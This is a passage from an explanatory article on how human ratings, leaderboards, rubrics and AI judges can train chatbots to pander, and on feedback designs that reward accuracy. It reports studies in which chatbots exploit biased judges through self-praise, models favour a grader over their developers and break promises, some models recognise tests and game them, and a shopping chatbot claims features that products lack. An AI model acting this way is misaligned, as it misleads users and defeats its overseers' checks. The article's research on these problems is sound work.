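Both corrections rely on patterns in existing votes, so they can discount quality along with style. For example, if longer answers are often better explained, correcting for length removes some of the credit for the explanation. Neither correction addresses pandering, because a short answer in a neutral tone can still endorse a myth.

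A newer correction, which Arena introduced in July 2026, accounts for factual accuracy. Arena extracts claims from a sample of answers and uses AI search agents to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. The answer with the higher average likelihood wins the factual comparison, and these results make up 25% of the combined score. Voters' preferences and factual accuracy were only weakly related, and most of the chatbots that voters ranked highest lost points.

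This comes closer to measuring pandering, but it covers only claims that the agents can check online. It leaves out opinions, so it would miss most approval of bad conduct and most undeserved praise. Averaging can also hide a serious mistake, because an answer that endorses one myth and adds nine true facts would still score about 90%.

Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* explains that the standard ranking uses only voters' preferences unless a visitor switches on the factual correction. As of April 2026, Arena published its text, image-understanding, search and document rankings both with and without style control. The search ranking has shown scores without style control by default since August 2025 because style affected search votes differently, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*.

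### Choosing the flattering chatbot

The results of rankings and A/B tests reflect many influences at once. *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) isolated the chatbot's attitude by giving the same GPT-4o model different instructions. A sycophantic version supported the user's views, a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking sides, and a challenging one questioned the user's reasoning. Five hundred people each briefly discussed a personal situation with all three, without knowing which was which, and then chose the one they most wanted to continue with.

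People chose the sycophantic version 54.6% of the time, when an even split would have given it a third. Those who chose it were more likely than the others to say their chatbot had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging version to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. But they were no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging version more often said theirs gave the most objective advice.

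Anyone who ranks the sycophantic version first also prefers it to each of the others. If people choose consistently, the sycophantic version would therefore win at least 54.6% of paired comparisons with the neutral version, which gives a reward gap of at least 0.18. With uniform scores and $\beta = 10$, a gap of 0.18 would raise the share of sycophantic answers from 30% to 73%.

Like the earlier experiments on personal conflicts, this one does not show that people prefer falsehoods. The neutral version may also have sounded unnatural, because a second step removed any validating language from its replies. A chatbot that sympathised with the user and still gave frank advice might have been chosen more often.

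### Does exposure change what people reward?

In a separate experiment, Ibrahim and colleagues followed 1,364 people for three weeks. Some discussed personal problems with one of the three chatbot versions in 12 sessions, and the rest used no chatbot. The topics involved questionable decisions, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone, where uncritical support could do harm.

Participants who used the sycophantic chatbot felt more understood than the neutral group from the start, and the difference grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot remembered nothing between sessions. By the end, they were almost as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions, rating them 5.51 on a seven-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. They didn't spend less time with other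 people, and Ibrahim and colleagues found no significant effect on how understood they felt by others or on their intellectual humility.

If exposure also makes people more likely to reward pandering, each round of training could make the next round's feedback worse. The experiment gives some reason to suspect this, because participants felt more understood with use, and feeling understood was a leading reason people chose the sycophantic version in the other experiment. But the neutral group also felt more understood, and participants' other ratings of their sessions stayed flat or fell slightly. The researchers also didn't ask participants to choose between answers before and after the three weeks, so they couldn't tell whether participants' preferences had changed.

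In 2026 Arena began turning some ordinary chats into contests partway through. Voters favoured answers from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the conversation, and Arena now corrects for this. They may have grown used to that company's style, or they may have picked its model because they already liked it.

Researchers could test this directly by showing all the groups the same unlabelled pairs of answers after three weeks, including pairs where the more agreeable answer endorses a mistake. Even a small change in preference would matter. If exposure raised the raters' preference for agreement in the earlier example from 55% to 58%, the trained model would agree 92% of the time instead of 76%.

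Agreement can also increase over repeated rounds of training even if nobody's preferences change. If the company used the model that agrees 76% of the time as the starting point for another round, and raters still preferred agreement 55% of the time, agreement would reach 96%.

### What users know

Users know things that an annotator reading the same conversation has to guess, such as whether the code ran, whether the chatbot understood the request, and whether an explanation was longer than they needed. OpenAI therefore found the click data useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

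User feedback also reveals problems that a company hasn't thought to test for. It helped lead OpenAI to withdraw the April update after the company's prepared tests had missed the problem. OpenAI admitted that it had not fully recognised how many people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

People want different things from a chatbot, too. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 45.4% of participants chose the neutral or the challenging version. A company could use feedback from individual users to give these people the frankness they prefer instead of imposing the majority's taste on them.

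But a click doesn't record which kind of knowledge the user relied on. Someone who asks for comments on a cover letter knows whether the chatbot's tone was discouraging, but may not know whether an employer would notice the faults it pointed out. A thumbs-down could mean that the criticism was wrong, needlessly harsh, or right but unwelcome. If the company reads a sample of these conversations, it can fix the wrong and harsh criticism and leave sound criticism alone. If it turns every thumbs-down into a penalty, it also trains the chatbot to withhold criticism that users need.

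## Does replacing human raters with AI judges remove the problem?

Replacing human raters with AI judges removes some of the reasons raters reward pandering, because an AI judge has no pride or pay at stake. It also costs much less. But an AI judge has tendencies from its own training and applies whatever criteria the developers give it. A chatbot can learn to produce answers the judge favors, much as it does with human raters.

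### What can replace a rater

Anthropic introduced the best-known alternative, Constitutional AI, in 2022. The company wrote a list of principles, and a language model picked which of two answers better fitted a principle. Those choices replaced human labels about harmlessness. The method can cover almost any question, because the judge needs only the answers and a principle. But if the principle is to choose the more honest answer, the judge still has to work out which answer is more honest.

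A rubric is more specific. It lists criteria for a particular prompt, each with a weight, and the judge decides whether the answer meets each one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine the verdicts into a score between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

$g_k$ is 1 if criterion $k$ holds and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight, which is negative if the criterion describes a fault. Rubrics suit medical advice, scientific explanations and writing, where no program can grade the answer but someone can list what a good one contains. According to *Rubric Dropout* (2026), rubrics have become a standard way to train models on such tasks.

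Automatic checks need no judge. *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual examples: running tests on a program, or comparing a numerical answer with the correct one. Similarly, a proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal mathematical proof. Flattery has no effect on these checks, but they work only where a program can verify the result.

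Developers often combine the methods. According to DigitalOcean, the Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its Kimi K2 model with rule-based checks for mathematics, coding and logic. For subjective tasks such as creative writing, the model compared its own answers using rubrics that included a rule against opening with praise.

Automatic checks can't catch most pandering, such as undeserved praise. Training on checkable tasks can even come with more pandering, as Yang and colleagues found with OLMo 3.

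### What the criteria reward

A rubric can favour pandering by omitting a criterion. Suppose a user asks for help with a talk claiming that nine tenths of the brain goes unused, which is a myth. The rubric gives 3 points for clarity, 2 for a vivid example and 1 for encouragement. Endorsing the myth has a weight of −4, and an answer that doesn't endorse it earns 4 points. The score is the share of possible points earned. A lively answer that endorses the myth meets the first three criteria and scores 0.6. A dry but clear correction scores 0.7. Without the criterion about the myth, the endorsement scores 1.0 and the correction 0.5.

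*RubricArmor* (2026) shows that rubrics written by language models can have this kind of omission. In one case, a poor answer received full marks until the researchers added a missing factual check.

Criteria can also reward pandering directly, even when they describe something desirable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues started with 3,602 values drawn from real conversations between people and AI, and searched for 20 that were likely to make an AI judge favour pandering, including supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. Claude Opus then wrote a rubric for each value, following instructions that did not mention sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric gave credit to answers that "validate" the user's views, and the social harmony rubric favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

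The researchers paired each rubric with one that prioritised the opposite value. They trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, on the 40 rubrics and tested each copy on messages containing doubtful claims. Copies trained to emphasise the chosen values agreed inappropriately 39.88% of the time, compared with 36.93% for those trained to suppress them. The gap averaged 2.95 percentage points and was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98. A copy trained with a neutral judge did so 37.89% of the time, so emphasising the values added only about two points.

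The gap grew throughout training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and might have grown further with more training. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose the 20 values because they expected these values to produce the effect. Emphasising 20 random values instead raised pandering in some cases and lowered it in others. The experiment therefore shows that well-meant criteria can teach a model to pander, but not how often companies' own rubrics do so.

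The training algorithm, called GRPO, helps to explain how a slight leaning in the judge can matter. For each prompt, the chatbot writes a group of answers, and training favours those that score above the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of answer $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. The full formula adds a tiny constant to $\sigma$ to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose four answers agree with the user and score 0.81, while four correct the user and score 0.80. The agreeing answers get +1 and the corrections get −1, the same as if the scores were 0.9 and 0.1. Other differences between real answers would usually weaken this effect, but when the answers are otherwise equally good, a tiny preference for agreement can determine the whole update.

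### How a chatbot exploits an AI judge

Even a sound rubric depends on the judge applying it correctly. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a chatbot on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. They had three leading models from different companies check the judge's decisions. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had newly marked as met and counted how many all three checkers rejected.

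With the weak judge, the undeserved share of this new credit rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. The weak judge often gave credit when an answer met only half of a criterion, or treated a point as made when the answer never stated it. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but far fewer of them. If a rubric requires an answer to correct the user's mistake, a judge that makes these mistakes might accept a vague hint as a correction.

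A better judge also can't make up for a rubric that rewards the wrong things. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that in the same experiment, judges using the rubric preferred the trained chatbot on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original chatbot on 78.4%. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should include, and training made the answers more complete but less concise and less accurate. The judges without a rubric were also AI models, so their preference doesn't settle which chatbot was better. Still, a rubric that mostly lists things to include does little to discourage a chatbot from adding praise or false claims.

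Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, note that developers of other rubric-trained systems have reported self-praise and a flattering tone. To study how this happens, the team gave a judge a known bias by adding a bonus whenever an answer showed a chosen feature. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, training with the ordinary judge raised a small model's score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

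The chatbot tended to exploit a bias sooner when the rewarded feature already appeared in good answers. On one dataset, a bonus for certain words took hold after about 116 training steps, and a bonus for self-praise after about 478. The words were slightly more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones, while self-praise was less common. Wang and colleagues did not test a bias towards agreement. But if most users' claims are true, good answers usually agree with them, so a chatbot would probably discover a judge's bias towards agreement early.

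*Rubric Dropout* offers a partial remedy by randomly ignoring some of the criteria at each training step, so the chatbot can't rely on the same few easy points every time. Dropping 30% to 50% of the criteria worked best, and the method raised the scores given by a stronger judge by up to 3% on one benchmark and 7% on another. The method makes individual criteria harder to exploit, but it can't supply criteria missing from the rubric.

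### When someone disagrees with the judge

AI judges can also pander to the people who use them. Wu, who had secretly swapped people's choices, ran a similar test on 15 AI judges. Each judge chose between two answers from HH-RLHF and explained its choice. In one version of the test, the next message calmly thanked it for choosing the other answer. Nine judges accepted this mistake at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33%.

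In another version, the message described the judge's choice correctly but said, without giving a reason, that the other answer was much better and added, "I think you should reconsider." Across 13 judges, the median rate of switching to the other answer was 91.4%. This leaves out two judges because a coding error had mixed the two versions of the test for them. Most of the judges could tell which answer they had chosen, so forgetting doesn't explain why they switched.

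Some judges noticed the swap only because their earlier explanation was still in the conversation. When Wu had them choose without explaining, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the false report 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Six judges noticed almost every swap with or without an explanation.

The 91.4% is not an error rate for AI labels, because the test didn't measure whether the judges' first choices favoured pandering, and in ordinary training nobody argues with a judge after it has chosen. Many of the judges were also small or older models, such as GPT-4o-mini. The result matters most for systems where a developer, a user or another model can challenge a verdict before the system records it.

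An answer's claims about its own quality can also sway an AI judge. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that a judge could give high scores to answers that claimed to be correct or to satisfy the rubric. The researchers re-marked such answers using a judge instructed to quote supporting text and not to reward these claims alone. Human raters can make the same mistake, as the experiments with confident wording showed, but a company can change an AI judge's instructions and re-mark every answer.

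### Learning what the grader wants

A chatbot can do well in training either by giving good answers or by working out what the grader rewards and supplying that. The two strategies look identical as long as the grader rewards good answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated them by changing what a model believed about its grader. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training.

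They trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that valued honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when told the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when told the grader rewarded honesty |
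|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version followed the grader in both cases, even though the documents described leaders who wanted the opposite. The gap between the two conditions grew from 16 to 78 points.

Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend on 14 coding tests where the disagreement was about harmless style choices, such as which quotation marks to use. Later versions of o3 more strongly favored the grader's preference over those of users, OpenAI's leadership and even an invented European law. But when the documents described a conflict between two of these other authorities, the models' choices changed comparatively little over training. This suggests that training made them more responsive to the grader in particular, not to documents in general.

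The grader in these documents was an automated program for marking code, so learning only to please people would not explain why a model favoured it. Paying attention to the grader works across many kinds of task, so training can reinforce it as a general strategy whether the grader is a person, an AI judge or a set of tests. The strategy leads to pandering when a human rater likes agreement, and to frank answers when an AI judge penalises pandering, but only for as long as the model treats that judge as the one marking its work.

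The experiment used coding tasks and models without safety training, so it doesn't show that released chatbots behave this way in conversation. Højmark and colleagues expect the tendency to depend on context. But a released model has shown milder signs of it. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.8 tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, apparently with only modest effects on its behaviour.

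A model of this kind could also do well on tests for pandering without being reliably honest. Some models in the study recognised that the researchers were testing them and chose the user's preference because they expected a grader to reward it.

### The case for AI judges

AI judges still have advantages over human raters. They apply the same instructions to the last comparison as to the first, and they don't skim to earn more per hour. The three models that Mahmoud and colleagues used as checkers agreed with human experts about as well as human graders agree with one another in similar work.

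But a consistent judge also repeats its mistakes, and if most of them go the same way, collecting more labels from that judge won't cancel them out. When Mahmoud and colleagues tested Qwen3-30B-A3B as a judge of medical answers, it wrongly gave credit in 37.1% of its decisions and wrongly withheld it in only 1.0%.

AI judges cost little, so a company can use them to check far more answers than people could. But companies may also be tempted to save money by using weak judges. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiment, the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, cost substantially more to run than GPT-4o-mini. A judge that can search the web can also do the checking that hurried annotators skip. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes one that looked for factual errors in ChatGPT's answers. People agreed with this judge on 75% of claims. When OpenAI examined the disagreements, it found that the judge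 tended to catch more real errors than the people did.

The strongest advantage may be that developers can read an AI judge's criteria. Someone who saw the instruction to avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong" could delete it before training began. Nobody can inspect a human rater's taste for agreement in the same way. A judge may also have preferences that its instructions don't mention, so developers can test it with pairs of answers in which one panders and count how often it chooses that one.

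Two companies have reported less pandering after they started grading answers for it. OpenAI scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores are better, the most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, the main GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 version that reasons before answering 0.040. In early tests with real users, sycophantic answers were 69% less common from the main GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

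Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) describes a more targeted effort. An automatic classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations where people asked Claude for personal advice, but in 25% of those about relationships. Sycophancy was also twice as common when users pushed back. Anthropic built artificial conversations based on the ways users pushed back, had Claude write two answers to each, and had a separate copy of Claude grade them against the company's written principles.

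The resulting model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship advice, and it improved on other subjects too. To make the test hard, Anthropic had the new model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already pandered.

These are large improvements, but neither company compared its model with one that differed only in the grading. Anthropic says it can't tell how much the new training data contributed. It also used Claude models both to grade the training answers and to measure the result, so a form of pandering that Claude doesn't recognise could be missed in both. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues, working outside Anthropic, tested 14 models without user profiles, inappropriate agreement ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, and some Claude models were close to zero. That shows a chatbot can largely avoid this kind of pandering, although it doesn't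 show that AI judges were the reason.

A score for pandering can discourage warranted agreement, as can the agreement penalty that Shapira and colleagues proposed. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, but added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses, which err in the opposite direction.

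## How could feedback be collected so that it rewards accuracy?

Suppose a user with a cold writes that antibiotics will clear it up faster, and asks whether to take the ones left over from last winter. In one answer, the chatbot sympathises, agrees that antibiotics will help, and reminds the user to drink plenty of water. In the other, it explains, correctly but a little briskly, that viruses cause colds, antibiotics don't work on viruses, and the tablets could cause side effects for no benefit.

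A user asked to pick the better of two answers may well pick the one that agrees with them. A company could get a different label for the same two answers by changing what it asks, whom it asks, which prompts it uses or when it asks.

### Asking about accuracy separately

Developers can ask raters whether each answer is correct, and then which one they like better. A rater who knows about antibiotics can mark the answer that agrees with the user as wrong and still say that it was nicer to read. Separate questions also reduce the confusion that Ghafouri and colleagues describe over words such as "helpful".

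The questions need careful definitions, because a polite correction can look like partial agreement. Blank and colleagues gave the language model that labelled their data a defined scale for agreement, from 0 for an answer that contradicts the user to 1 for one that explicitly affirms the claim. A polite answer that mostly resisted the claim scored 0.25. Praise and warmth counted as agreement only if they endorsed the content of the claim. Human raters could use the same rule, so the sympathy in the antibiotics answer would not count as agreement.

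The company then has to combine the two judgments. Suppose 60% of raters like the agreeing answer better, which gives it a lead of 0.41, while 90% judge the correction more accurate, which gives the correction a lead of 2.20. If accuracy receives a share $w$ of the weight, the agreeing answer's overall lead is:

$$0.41\,(1-w) - 2.20\,w = 0.41 - 2.61\,w$$

The correction scores higher overall once accuracy has more than about 16% of the weight. Alternatively, the company could use the liking scores only to choose among answers that raters judged correct, so that a pleasant tone could never make up for a false claim.

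Some public datasets already contain separate scores, such as HelpSteer2, in which annotators rate correctness apart from overall helpfulness. But other qualities of an answer can still affect its correctness score. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd-workers marked irrelevant answers as less factual too. Raters also need the time, knowledge or tools to check the claim, and the extra question adds to the cost.

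A chatbot could still score well for accuracy while pandering. It might truthfully tell the user that many people with colds ask for antibiotics, but leave out that antibiotics don't work on colds. The screen would therefore also need a question about whether the answer omits something the user needs to know.

### Marking the passages at fault

A low accuracy score doesn't show which sentence was wrong. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to collect feedback on specific passages. Four annotators read pairs of long answers that a small Llama model had written to difficult questions about news articles, online reviews and other documents. They highlighted the passages they liked or disliked, ticked reasons for each highlight, and chose the better answer.

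Choosing and highlighting took 455 seconds per pair, 9% longer than the 419 seconds for choosing alone. The percentage increase was small partly because choosing already took about seven minutes. If highlighting added the same 36 seconds to a one-minute comparison, the comparison would take 60% longer.

The model then rewrote each answer, fixing one disliked passage at a time. Each new version was paired with the one before it and treated as the preferred answer, so 277 answers produced 1,303 pairs. Human judges compared models trained in different ways. The model trained on these pairs scored 1634 on a chess-style rating scale, and the one trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. That 169-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of direct comparisons, but it is uncertain, with a 95% range from 4 to 247 points.

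The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of highlighting from that of rewriting. The model trained on rewrites also learned to imitate the finished versions first, unlike the model trained on ordinary choices. Annotators marked what they disliked, which was not necessarily false, so we can learn little about pandering from the result.

The method could still suit the problem well. An annotator would highlight the false claim about antibiotics and leave the sympathy alone, so the rewritten answer would differ mainly in that claim. The reward model would then be less likely to learn to penalize sympathy or to reward corrections for being brisk.

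However, annotators almost never agreed on the exact passages. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the annotators to mark every fault, so leaving a passage unmarked didn't mean they approved of it. This is a weakness when the aim is accuracy, because a false sentence that the annotator overlooks stays in the preferred answer. Annotators also can't highlight a missing warning, so a model trained on highlights alone could learn to pander by leaving things out instead of making false statements.

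### Having someone else judge

Shapira and colleagues' author-coupling conjecture suggests that the person who asks a question shouldn't be the one who judges the accuracy of the answers. The company would show the two answers about antibiotics to a stranger, who would choose the correction if they knew the user was wrong.

Nobody appears to have tested the rule by training models on both kinds of label. The closest comparison that used real raters, by Broukhim and colleagues, covered only harmless topics.

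Independent raters help only if they don't share the mistake. In the earlier example, strangers chose the agreeing answer 30% of the time for an unusual false belief and 60% for a common one. If five strangers vote and the majority decides, those figures become 16% and 68%. Voting therefore reduces the damage from unusual false beliefs but increases the damage from common ones.

To avoid this, the company could first ask raters a factual question, such as whether antibiotics help with a cold, and give conversations on that subject only to those who answer correctly. It would need an answer key, but one question could qualify a rater for many conversations.

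This arrangement costs more than collecting users' clicks because the company has to pay the strangers, and it lets them read conversations that may be private. It also leaves out what only the user knows, such as whether the chatbot understood the request. The company could ask users about that and ask someone else only about accuracy. A chatbot could still get good ratings for falsehoods that most strangers believe.

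### The same question with opposite opinions

A company can also test whether the chatbot's answer depends on the user's opinion. It writes a second version of the prompt, in which the user says that antibiotics won't help with a cold and asks whether to throw the old ones away. A pandering chatbot recommends the tablets to the first user and tells the second that they are useless. Each user may be happy with the answer, and so may a rater who sees only one conversation, so someone has to compare the two answers to find the contradiction.

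The reward therefore has to depend on the pair, for example through a penalty:

$$\lambda\,|e_{\text{for}} - e_{\text{against}}|$$

Here $e$ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly an answer endorses the antibiotics when the user is for or against them, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The pandering chatbot scores 1 with the user who is for them and 0 with the user who is against them, so it receives the full penalty. A chatbot that corrects the mistaken user and agrees with the other scores 0 both times and receives no penalty.

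But a chatbot also avoids the penalty if it recommends antibiotics to both users or tells both of them that it depends. Giving both users the same answer is evidence against pandering, but it isn't evidence that the answer is true, so the company still needs to judge accuracy.

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) shows where comparing a model's responses to opposing opinions is informative. On each topic, the researchers gave a model two opposing opinions, 20 times each. On tea against coffee, it agreed with one side 100% of the time and the other 95% of the time, which does little harm. On the shape of the earth, it always agreed with one side and never with the other. The result on sugar was more worrying, because the model agreed with one side 90% of the time and the other about 74% of the time on a question that the researchers classed as partly factual.

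*SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested a related method that needs no ratings. It used a prompt with ten worked examples of considering what the answer would be under the opposite assumption before reaching a conclusion. The prompt significantly reduced sycophancy on debate questions. These studies measured models' answers, so they don't show how well people can judge such pairs.

The design needs two answers for every question, and someone has to check that the two prompts differ only in the user's opinion. This is easy for a question about antibiotics but harder when a user complains about an unfair manager, because reversing the opinion may also change the events described. A chatbot could also give both users the same verdict but still pander by giving each one mostly the evidence they would like to hear.

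### Balancing true and false claims

In the earlier shortcut calculation, agreement earned a bonus of 1.39 because 80% of users' claims were true. For any share $q$ of true claims, the bonus is:

$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q}$$

The dataset should contain as many true user claims as false ones, so that agreement by itself isn't rewarded. For every user who wrongly expects antibiotics to cure a cold, for example, it should include one who rightly expects them not to. Accurate raters will then prefer the response that corrects the first user and the response that agrees with the second.

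Balancing the dataset works only if raters are equally accurate on true and false claims. If they choose the agreeing answer 95% of the time when the claim is true and 55% when it is false, they still choose it in 75% of comparisons in a balanced dataset, which gives agreement a bonus of 1.10. Balancing removes the effect of the mix of claims but not the raters' own bias.

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, trained two small models on 1,000 preference pairs in which a user suggested an answer to a trivia question. Half of the suggestions were right, and the preferred reply agreed with right answers and corrected wrong ones. Agreement with wrong users fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. The data was balanced so that the models would still agree with users who were right, but these figures don't show whether they did. The labels came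 from an answer key, so the experiment didn't test human raters.

Pandey also found a reason to expect such training to work. Switching off a small set of components inside Gemma-2-2B nearly tripled its agreement with wrong users but hardly changed its accuracy when it judged facts on their own. The model seems to detect many of the errors it agrees with, so training can draw on information it already has.

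A company could reweight its existing ratings instead of collecting new ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend, among other things, checking and reweighting preference data by whether the user's claim is valid. The main difficulty is finding out which claims are true. Suppose a dataset has 8,000 true claims and 2,000 false ones, and the checker gets 5% of each wrong. The group it labels false then contains 1,900 false claims and 400 true ones. If the company gives both groups equal total weight, true claims still carry 58% of the total, and the bonus for agreement is 0.32. That is much smaller than the 1.39 without reweighting, but strong optimisation pressure could still enlarge it.

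A dataset can also be balanced overall but unbalanced within particular groups of claims. If confident users are usually right and hesitant ones usually wrong, a chatbot can learn to agree with users who sound confident. The company would also have to balance the claims within each topic and each level of confidence.

When most real users are right, a chatbot has some reason to accept a claim it can't check. Training it on examples where half the claims are false teaches it to ignore that reason. Raters could limit this harm by preferring answers that express uncertainty when the claim is hard to check.

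### Rating after the consequences

People often discover that advice was bad only after they have followed it. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) proposed delaying the rating until the rater has seen what the advice led to. Real consequences can be harmful or slow to appear, so they had a language model simulate them. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

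The main test of hindsight feedback was set in an online shop. A customer needs a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and sees three products but not their full descriptions, which the chatbot can see. The customer asks the chatbot questions, then buys something or leaves. With ordinary feedback, the customer rates the chatbot right away, but with hindsight feedback, the customer first learns whether the purchase has the feature.

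A large Llama model played the customers, simulated the outcomes and chose between the services of two shops. Liang and colleagues used 10,000 of these choices to train each small chatbot. They used a score called true utility to measure how well the customer did. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product without the feature scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid. For example, paying \$1,860 when the cheapest suitable television cost \$1,438 scores 0.77.

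With ordinary feedback, one chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Its customers' average satisfaction was 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but their true utility was −0.71. With hindsight feedback, satisfaction fell to 0.41, while true utility rose to 0.18.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with the help of another pair of trained chatbots. Buyers who learned the outcome could keep or return the product, and the researchers used this choice to measure regret.

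| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned what they had bought. This is strong evidence that immediate ratings can miss seriously bad advice. It is weaker evidence about training on human hindsight, because an AI judge supplied the training labels and people tested only the finished chatbots. A separate check found that the AI judge's preference matched the majority of 30 people in every scenario, but it covered only ten scenarios. The shoppers also chose from a short list of questions and received replies generated in advance.

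Training on hindsight feedback about shopping had little effect on pandering in other areas. In one test, answers changed with the user's stated preferences 68.5% of the time before training, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training on hindsight feedback.

### When the simulated outcome is wrong

Simulated consequences can be useful even when they are partly wrong. The simulator doesn't see the chatbot's sales talk, so the chatbot can't improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating. When Liang and colleagues used the small chatbot's own model as the simulator instead of the large one, true utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12.

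But a simulator with consistent errors would still reward bad advice, and preference training can cause such errors. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) started with a model that predicted the outcomes of actions accurately, with an average error of 2.4 percentage points for hazards. After further training on comparisons from a truthful judge, the model gave 33 to 43 percentage points of probability to outcomes that could not occur. Training on outcomes instead kept this figure at or below 1.4 points. A company that simulates consequences should therefore train the simulator on what happened, not on which prediction a judge preferred.

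The chatbot can also be rewarded for misleading customers about facts that the outcome doesn't reveal. In one of Liang's examples, a customer wants the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. One suitable model costs \$950 and another costs \$770. The chatbot trained on hindsight said that only the \$950 model was suitable. The customer bought it, found that the racks adjusted, and had no way of learning about the cheaper one.

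Consequences may also arrive after the rating. Liang and colleagues show that when the rater sees $N$ further steps, the error in comparing two ways of behaving is at most:

$$\frac{\gamma^{N+1}\,(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the best and worst possible results of a single step, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later steps count for less. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and results between 0 and 1, the largest possible error is 9 if the rater sees no further steps, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. The company has to wait or simulate for longer when consequences take longer to appear.

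Waiting to collect feedback wouldn't necessarily help in the antibiotics example. Most colds pass on their own, so the user who takes the tablets recovers within a week or two and thanks the chatbot. The user knows the outcome but not what would have happened without the tablets. A simulation could show both courses, but only if it already included the fact that antibiotics don't cure colds.

### Satisfaction over a longer period

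Companies can also collect hindsight feedback from real users, by asking them again after a few days or recording whether they return a purchase. This is slow, and many users won't reply. Those who do may differ from the rest, for example because the advice went badly enough that they want to complain. Repeat visits are easier to count, but they are a poor substitute because participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments said they were more likely to return to the chatbot that gave approving replies.

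Users' next messages are a faster and cheaper source of feedback. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method in which the model uses the user's follow-up to recalculate how likely it would have been to write each word of its earlier answer. If the user asked for a yes or no and complains about getting a paragraph, the paragraph's words become less likely, and training discourages them.

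This works well when the follow-up reports a fact, such as an error message from a program, but it could also teach pandering. If the user with the cold replies that the correction is wrong, the same calculation may penalize the correct sentences. The company would need to separate messages that report what happened from messages that only express displeasure.

### Questions without an answer key

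Many questions have no agreed answer, so raters can't mark a response to them as correct. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use labels that set contested, value-based and unverifiable claims apart, and designers of a rating screen could use these labels to choose what to ask raters. For a contested claim, raters could judge whether the answer gets the underlying facts right and presents the main considerations fairly.

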